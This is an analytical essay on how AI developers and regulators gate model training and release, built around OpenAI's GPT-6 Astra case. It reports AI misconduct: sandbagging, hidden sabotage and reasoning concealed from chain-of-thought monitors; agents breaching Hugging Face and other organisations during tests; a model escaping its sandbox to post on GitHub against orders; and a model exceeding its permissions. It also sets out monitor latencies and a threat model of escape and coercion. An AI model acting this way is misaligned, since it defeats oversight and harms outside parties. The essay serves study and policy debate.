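GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical threshold. In early August 2026, tests over a few days showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing the model.

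OpenAI was already under pressure because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would change its Preparedness Framework to more fully cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun and that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

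On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits (working attacks on a flaw). A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

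The strongest evidence for the Critical designation came from OpenAI's own security experts and appears in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to offer it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain greater control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

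Astra's perfect score on the public test ExploitBench was less convincing. In this test, a model has to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about old flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. On the new test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

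The first four rows below measure what the models could do in an attack, and the last two measure how well they behaved.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
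| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Cyber jailbreak tests | Refuse forbidden requests from people using tricks to get help | 91.5% | 59% |
| Decoy test | Try to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task | 0% | 56% |

Irregular, an outside security firm, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI therefore chose the more cautious reading of mixed evidence when it rated Astra Critical.

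The refusal rate looks less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, and these requests were deliberately difficult. An attacker would also have to get past the separate programs OpenAI uses to block dangerous answers and its monitoring for suspicious patterns of use.

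One of those further safeguards had become less reliable. Some of OpenAI's monitoring programs read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, for signs of unauthorised action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no general increase in bad behaviour, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. But the chain-of-thought and concealment results weakened the case for relying on monitoring if the model's training had gone wrong.

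### The release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what people had given it permission to do. In November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

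In Cooper's terms this is a "hold" rather than a "kill", because OpenAI could still release the model later. But it is good evidence that the company can turn down a launch, even after presumably paying for most of the training.

### Changing the criteria during a review

The first of the five conditions for a gate is that somebody writes the criteria before the evidence arrives. OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber ability in April 2025, sixteen months before Astra's test results, and kept to it even though doing so delayed a major product. It also retired two biology tests, which it had started working to replace before it began testing Astra. It dropped one partly because transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had found a hint about the number of correct answers. OpenAI still reported Astra's scores on both tests. Astra got 0% on one, where 30% would have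 been a warning sign, and about 11% on the other, where the warning level was 90%, so replacing the tests did not hide a failure.

OpenAI was much less prepared to say which safeguards a Critical model needed. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified them, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already said that the response to Critical capabilities was still missing. OpenAI introduced stricter security requirements in August 2026, when Astra already existed, and continued the work that met them.

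Under the framework, staff must also set how effective each safeguard has to be. The 1 September announcement gives a refusal rate of 91.5% but no pass mark. The internal Safeguards Report may contain one, but readers of the announcement can't tell whether Astra needed 90%, 95% or just a better score than Sol. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, would have to explain why a figure like this was good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes such cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

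OpenAI's leaders can also change the criteria. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, as with a launch. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has 30 days to publish a material change to that document, so it could apply a new rule before outsiders know about it. The changes it announced during Astra's review made the requirements stricter, but little in its procedure would prevent it from relaxing a rule to let a model through.

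Developers reply that thresholds have to change because knowledge is changing fast. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for High cyber ability because models now do so well on them that the scores are no longer very informative. It is still learning where to set the limits on new tests. For four biology tests related to the Critical threshold, it chose provisional levels with advice from inside and outside the company, and said it expected to revise its methods and thresholds. Astra did not reach the provisional level on any of the four tests.

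OpenAI's leaders want this flexibility in any industry-wide rules. In late November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold, and the limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grew. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

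The developers are right that a test can stop being useful, and Sethi and Iqbal's survey suggests that rigid criteria can stop a team from learning. But drug regulators let researchers change a trial partway through if the researchers wrote rules for the changes beforehand. AI developers could similarly promise that changes during a review will only tighten the requirements for the model under review, and that looser requirements will apply only to later models. OpenAI could then replace a test that is no longer useful without setting an easier one for a model it is eager to sell.

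### Who produces the evidence

OpenAI's staff chose most of Astra's tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Under the framework, the company uses outside testers when it thinks a launch warrants them and suitable ones are available. The leaders who decide on launches also appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, for one-year terms. Similarly, defence programme managers often recruit their own readiness assessors.

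Outsiders contributed evidence on Astra, some of it unfavourable. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested early versions of the model and found the highest scores it had yet recorded on two tests of biological knowledge. In a test of evading biosecurity screening, a version without the usual refusals produced the first answer that SecureBio had given full marks, though its experts doubted that the method would work well in practice. OpenAI published these findings along with its own. After the launch, on 9 September, it added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

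OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will be able to examine unreleased models, training data and source code, and to question researchers. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

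In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give them the same access as employees. For instance, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI signed the agreements on 16 November, too late for Astra's launch. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they will help with later launches mainly by showing whether OpenAI's own tests and monitoring can be trusted.

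### Who can say no

OpenAI names the chief executive or a delegate as the person who decides on a launch. That person can refuse one, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company is willing to do so. The Safety Advisory Group cannot refuse a launch. OpenAI says that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and that the leadership can decide without it. The board can overrule the leadership, but it does not have to approve a launch first.

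The chief executive is also responsible for the company's growth, and may have approved the model's training and internal use before deciding whether to release it. Staw's experiment suggests that people are poor judges of projects they chose themselves. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes further in a lawsuit filed in November, claiming that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. This is an allegation, not a court's finding, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it.

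We can't judge how strict the reviews are from a single refusal. Developers don't disclose every model they considered releasing, so outsiders can't calculate how often they refuse a launch. A low refusal rate might also be harmless, as it is at the final review of new drugs, because sponsors have already dropped most of the weak candidates. An AI developer can likewise add safeguards until a model passes, as OpenAI did with Astra. But the drug industry publishes how many candidates failed at each earlier phase, while an AI developer can abandon a model without outsiders knowing.

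OpenAI also tells the Safety Advisory Group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible if a small restriction removes the danger. However, it encourages reviewers to look for conditions under which a model can launch, which may make them slow to consider whether it should launch at all.

### Work that starts before the decision

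For the step from internal use to public release, OpenAI's review of Astra met the condition that the next stage can't begin without a decision. The company delayed parts of the launch for several weeks, and it kept the most dangerous functions from ordinary users when it went ahead.

The Critical threshold is harder to enforce because it is also supposed to control development. OpenAI can't be sure a model has Critical abilities until it can test the model, and by then some of the development the rule was meant to control has already happened. Read strictly, the instruction to "halt further development" would have stopped all work on improving Astra on 7 August. OpenAI might answer that its August requirements supplied the missing standard, and that staff needed to keep working with the model to make it safer.

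A launch review also happens after the developer has paid for training, so a developer that refuses a launch saves none of that money and loses the sales. The company in the worked example of a gate gained by refusing bad projects before it paid to develop them. An AI developer that refuses a launch avoids some losses, such as those from lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but much of the benefit goes to people the model might have harmed. It therefore has a weaker financial reason to refuse than Cooper's manufacturer does, even if the total harm would be far greater.

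### The model that reviewers test

The last condition is that the released version is the one the reviewers examined. OpenAI deliberately departs from this condition when testing for dangerous abilities, because a version that rarely refuses better shows the worst an attacker could do. This is reasonable as long as the released version is no more capable than the tested one. However, reviewers need to test safeguards in the form that customers will encounter. SecureBio examined both kinds of version, including two versions of Astra with safeguards.

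A developer can also give users different permissions for the same trained model. The results on recent V8 flaws in the September announcement came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not from the version that most customers use. They show what OpenAI has to guard against, but they don't measure how much help an ordinary user could get. Good refusal rates in the public version are also little evidence of what a vetted tester might do with fewer restrictions, so OpenAI also has to judge whether it can trust the people it gives this access to.

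Within four weeks of the launch, OpenAI was using Astra to run a new product called dots, agents that run continuously and carry out tasks for their users. It added an appendix about them to the system card on 29 September. Such agents can do things that a chat service can't, even with the same underlying model. The framework requires a new review if a significant new feature means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers the product.

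## Reviews before training and internal use

A launch review is early enough only if the model can do little harm before its release. Drug regulators require clearance before the first volunteer takes a dose, years before the drug can be sold, because the risk to people begins with that dose. For an AI model, the comparable moment is when it can first affect something outside the developer's test systems.

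METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a model can pose risks well before launch. Tests run just before release come too late to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. METR was concerned about agents that might sabotage research, copy themselves off the company's computers, or persuade and coerce people into helping them. It pointed out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. It also objected to developing models in secret, which can put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

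A model that can run code and use a network may escape through its own actions, whereas a candidate drug stays where it is until somebody administers it. In this respect the model is more like a pathogen, so the developer has to contain it as well as decide who may use it.

### Harm before launch in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

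OpenAI's review procedure at the time focused mainly on release. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the company had not yet given any model that rating. OpenAI later explained that its internal monitoring concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

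After retesting, OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but it is plausible, because developers often test models for dangerous abilities without those safeguards. The version with the fewest safeguards is therefore used inside the company, often before the launch review meets. If a developer applies its strictest rules only to public releases, it guards that version less carefully than the safer one it sells.

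In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to its own report of the same breaches, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions that Meta has also revealed an incident of this kind. Because a misconfigured evaluation is a fault in how the lab runs its tests, a launch review that examines a model's abilities and refusals could easily miss it, and would in any case come after the damage.

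Internal use has also caused problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, given to some staff, that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI told it to post the results of one task only to the company's Slack workspace. The task's public instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already copied the idea. No harm resulted, but a model could expose a customer's records or a working exploit in the same way, and removing the post would not undo the leak.

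OpenAI's evaluations of this model had missed the behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions, and then let a limited group use the model again. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. OpenAI sees the episode as support for deploying models gradually. Limited access did help expose the fault early, but the people who read the GitHub post were outside the group with access.

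These cases support METR's argument about timing more than its specific fears. METR's investigators thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An agent can break into someone else's computers merely because it is too determined to finish a task, so a developer can't wait for signs of a hostile model before tightening containment.

### Pauses and new rules

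Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, over the same period | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced in August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
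| OpenAI, after an escape on 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, reported by 1 December | Pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks |

Anthropic gave the August details in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it had decided on the six-week delay independently of any safety incidents.

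During the August pause, OpenAI changed how it runs experiments. It now requires stronger isolation for any code that a model writes, and has arranged its networks so that one compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a probable breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

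The time limits are long for this kind of work. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate, so an hour may pass before anyone stops a model. The model that posted to GitHub took about an hour to escape its sandbox.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under the new requirements but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Twenty-three days later, a model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in the company's network controls and queried a public chatbot. IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that the resulting pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a central control that, according to the same article, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, so deciding to give the order is now likely to take far longer than carrying it out.

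The second escape suggests that the August improvements were real but incomplete. OpenAI has since concluded that it should train frontier models without any live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox. It also monitors the model being trained, because it accepts that a sandbox alone can't reliably contain a highly capable model.

After a model passes the safety review that now ends the research stage, employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's good behaviour and live monitoring. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but the rule does not require it to. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

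### A safety case for a model that does not exist yet

On 28 September, OpenAI went further and said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives the fullest account of how a review would work. The team running the training writes the case, and a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

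This is a stricter gate than the one before launch, where the Safety Advisory Group only advises. The training team doesn't have sole control of the evidence, and a single reviewer can refuse approval. However, some reviewers lead the research that a veto would delay, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan would be a great advance if OpenAI carried out all of it, though he wasn't sure it would be enough.

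The hard part is deciding what evidence can support the case. Mowshowitz lists four claims that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, will examine: that training did not encourage models to work against their developer, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. All four are worth checking for an existing model, but before pretraining there is no model to check. Before reinforcement learning there is one, but the training is meant to change it, so earlier findings may no longer apply.

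Feakins, Habli and Morgan work in safety assurance, the discipline that produces safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Most proposed safety cases for AI argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong with it. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and passing its test flights is only part of the evidence.

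A developer can justify its decisions before the model exists. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. This ability comes partly from the pretraining data, so the developer can filter that data. Some dangerous material will get through, so the developer also plans to train the model to refuse such requests, and because refusals fail too, it adds another safeguard. It records the risk it expects to remain, and a named person either accepts that risk or pays for more protection. Before choosing a new design, managers could likewise ask whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

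A calculation supports their view that the argument can't rest on tests alone. Suppose a developer has its best existing model make 500 attempts to escape from a training environment, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the chance of escape could still be as high as 0.6% per attempt. If training consists of a million tasks, and the new model tries to escape in each, that rate would allow 6,000 escapes. Most tasks would give it far less reason to try, so the real number should be much lower. But the new model may also be better at escaping than the old one, and testing the old model can't show how much better. An argument from design, such as the absence of any physical connection to the internet, depends less on how capable the new model is.

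A case for training would therefore combine facts about the environment, decisions about data and rewards, and results from smaller runs, and it would state when it stops being valid. For example, if the model exceeded a given score on a test of cyberattack ability, training would pause until somebody revised the case. OpenAI's guidelines include part of this, requiring staff to have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if they discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

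Feakins and colleagues would still object to how OpenAI has divided the work. They criticise an earlier proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions in one stage affect the risks in the next. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and leave out internal and external deployment. Feakins and colleagues would prefer one document that passes from stage to stage, which would help a model in the way a good handoff helps a prototype.

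They sketch an argument covering two hazards to show what a case could look like, but don't test whether writing one prevents accidents. They also warn of "paper safety", in which staff fill in documents to approve what managers have already decided. A dissenting report makes this less likely if its writer has enough time and no reason to fear the training team.

### Would gates on every experiment stop research?

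Researchers learn by trying things they can't fully justify beforehand. If a laboratory starts 1,000 runs a week and each review takes two hours of staff time, it needs 50 full-time reviewers, and researchers have to wait for their decisions. This would hold back safety research along with everything else. When OpenAI raised its security requirements in August, it reported great costs and delays, and a significant number of projects stayed on hold until staff could move them to safer systems. These included safety and alignment projects, which OpenAI prioritized.

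This is a good argument against reviewing every experiment, but a developer could instead review an environment once and then let researchers run any experiment inside it. The review would cover the environment's network connections, its monitoring and the most capable model it may hold. Researchers would need another review to add a tool, open a route to the internet or bring in a stronger model. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters in August that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek. OpenAI's monitoring rule already works roughly like this, since it covers training and evaluation with tools only when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

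The objection still has some force at the frontier, where each new model may be too capable for a sandbox that contained the last one. Reviews would then be frequent where researchers are most impatient. Drug developers accept a comparable delay before the first human dose, but they know that the dose creates the exposure and can count the people who receive it, whereas an AI developer has to judge how likely a sandbox is to fail.

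Developers still need a gate at launch, because release exposes the model to customers who may want to misuse it, and no review during training can show how well its refusals will hold up against them. But launch is too late to switch from free research to strict operation. Researchers can keep experimenting with the model for months and changing it daily, as long as the developer runs the systems that contain it as a controlled operation from the first day the model has tools. In July, OpenAI was still treating containment as part of the experiment.

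## Whether a regulator or the developer decides

FDA's reviewers don't work for the company whose drug they judge, unlike the people who review a frontier AI model for its developer. They receive data on individual patients and can redo the company's calculations. US law bars the company from selling the drug without FDA's approval. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, so FDA can refuse approval without showing that the drug is dangerous.

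Dietary supplements show why it matters who has the burden of proof. A company can sell a supplement in the United States without approval, and FDA has to show that it is unsafe before removing it. In 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, FDA proposed limits on supplements containing the herbal stimulant ephedra, but it didn't ban them until 2004. A new drug with the same record would have stayed off the market until its maker had resolved the safety concerns.

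FDA's veto also affects companies long before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that companies run more tests than they otherwise would because FDA sets a higher standard than they would set themselves. A drug company also expects to seek approval for newer and more profitable products later, so it has good reason to maintain its relationship with FDA.

FDA is less independent than the law alone suggests. Since 1992 companies have paid it fees with their applications, and industry fees now cover most of the cost of its drug reviews. The fee doesn't depend on the decision, but Congress has to renew the system every five years, and FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, including the deadlines for its reviews. Politicians can intervene too. In 2011 the health secretary overruled FDA when it wanted to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive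 without a prescription.

FDA also depends on trials that companies design, run and pay for, and it has less influence after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

### Harm that the company does not pay for

The worked example of a gate counted only the company's own money. With a test that let through one in ten bad projects, the company gained an average of $1.2 million per project.

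Now suppose that every bad project that passes also costs other people $100 million. Bad projects that pass make up 8% of all projects, so the harm averages 0.08 × 100 = $8 million per project. The company still gains $1.2 million per project, but society as a whole loses $6.8 million.

| Arrangement | Company's result | Harm to others | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | −5 | 80 | −85 |
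| Perfect test | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| One bad project in ten passes | +1.2 | 8 | −6.8 |
| A second test, costing 1 more, lets only one bad project in a hundred pass | +0.92 | 0.8 | +0.12 |

The last row shows why it matters who decides. The second test would turn a large loss for society into a small gain, but it would lower the company's profit, so a company that considers only its own profit won't pay for it. Society breaks even only when about one in 44 bad projects passes, while the company breaks even when one in four does.

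The example favors the company by assuming that harmful products also fail in the market. An AI model that is very good at breaking into computers may also be very good at writing software and sell well, in which case its developer would lose money by holding it back.

Legal liability is an alternative to a regulator. If courts made the company pay for just 4% of the harm, the second test would be worth paying for. But liability works badly when nobody can trace the damage to a particular model, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which few companies could pay.

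### What approval needs and frontier AI lacks

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. They ask what makes this system work for drugs and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI, but they don't argue that it is the best way to regulate anything.

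A regulator first needs a product it can define. A drug is a particular molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. A language model changes when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools, and companies other than its developer can do both. The regulator has to decide which changes create a new product and how much it can learn about other versions from an accident with one.

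It also needs tests that measure the danger. Drug reviewers usually know what to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do, and nobody can say how likely many of the known possibilities are. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

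Testing has improved since 2024, and the experts who watched Astra break into a browser learned something definite about its abilities. Such tests can justify demanding stronger safeguards. But to compare benefits and harms as FDA does for a drug, a regulator would also need to know how likely somebody is to misuse the model and how much damage would follow, and ability tests can't measure either.

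A third condition is that most of the harm occurs after release. An abandoned drug candidate is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief could copy an abandoned AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore asked whether a regulator should also have to approve large training runs or the data centres that hold dangerous models. The attack on Hugging Face, which came from unreleased agents, strengthens the case for requiring such approval.

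Finally, the regulator has to know who is developing what. Drug trials involve hospitals, ethics boards and public registers, so a company can hardly run one in secret. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could probably detect it, and few companies can afford it. But cheaper methods would let smaller laboratories train such models, and anyone can modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it up. Regulators would also need many more staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

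Several of these problems weaken a developer's own review just as much. OpenAI's staff also lack a complete list of dangers and have to decide when a changed model needs a new review. But the developer knows more about its model than a regulator would, and it can replace a bad test sooner. A regulator has better incentives, so the choice between them depends on how much of the developer's information the regulator can obtain.

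### Arguments for starting now and for not starting

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed FDA-style oversight of the most capable models in *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof and regulators to examine the evidence throughout a model's life rather than only once. The AI Now Institute also draws on drug regulation, and argues that a regulator's power to refuse a product makes companies produce information that nobody would otherwise have.

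The FDA's history supports the case for a regulator. According to Carpenter and Ezell, its standards developed together with pharmacology and clinical trial methods, especially in cancer research. The FDA did not wait for perfect tests. On this view, poor tests for AI are a reason to create a regulator that can demand better ones. But a new agency may write today's poor tests into rules that are hard to change.

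Critics object that approval would delay useful products and protect the largest companies. If a regulator in the worked example stops every bad product but also half of the good ones, the company makes nothing on average and the public loses those good products. If each good product is worth more than $68 million to people other than its maker, this regulator does more harm than the company's own gate, which lets some bad products through. A model that speeds up medical research could easily be worth that much, and voters rarely blame officials for keeping such a product off the market.

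Large companies can also afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety worries to lobby for rules that build an anti-competitive "moat". Requiring approval only for the few companies at the frontier would reduce this problem. OpenAI wants frontier rules to work that way, as Lehane, its head of global affairs, explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when an industry has few companies, so the concentration that critics fear might be convenient for a regulator.

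The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, objects that any point at which officials can block a model will eventually become a tool of political power, and argues that voluntary testing by the government would be enough. American courts might also decide that the Constitution protects AI models or their output as speech. The government would then probably have to justify each refusal promptly before a judge, and would lose the advantage that the FDA gets from putting the burden of proof on the company.

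### Laws that require reports

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a frontier developer to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires the developer of a model that could pose very large-scale risks to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the Commission a report on each such model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market, but they don't have to wait for an answer.

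Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require changes, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Commission has to build the case against a model, while in drug regulation the burden of proof is on the company.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials the means to check their claims. It presents the law as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and in New York, where the law takes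 effect on 1 January 2027.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these laws with foreign ones, found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice passed. State laws therefore mostly turn voluntary disclosure into a legal duty. This makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own policy, but the company still writes the policy and decides whether to launch.

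### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary federal review. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

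The order also rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the review could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a qualifying model was too narrow, or 30 days was too short.

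The White House completed the detailed framework by the beginning of August but kept it secret. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say which companies took part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

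Outsiders know its contents only through leaks. According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report based on three sources, the review exempts open-source models. Officials examine the others in secure facilities, and the developer's staff can make only limited use of a model during the 30 days. If that is right, the review restricts internal use, which FDA-style approval before sale would not. The open-source exemption leaves a large gap, though, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once other people have downloaded it.

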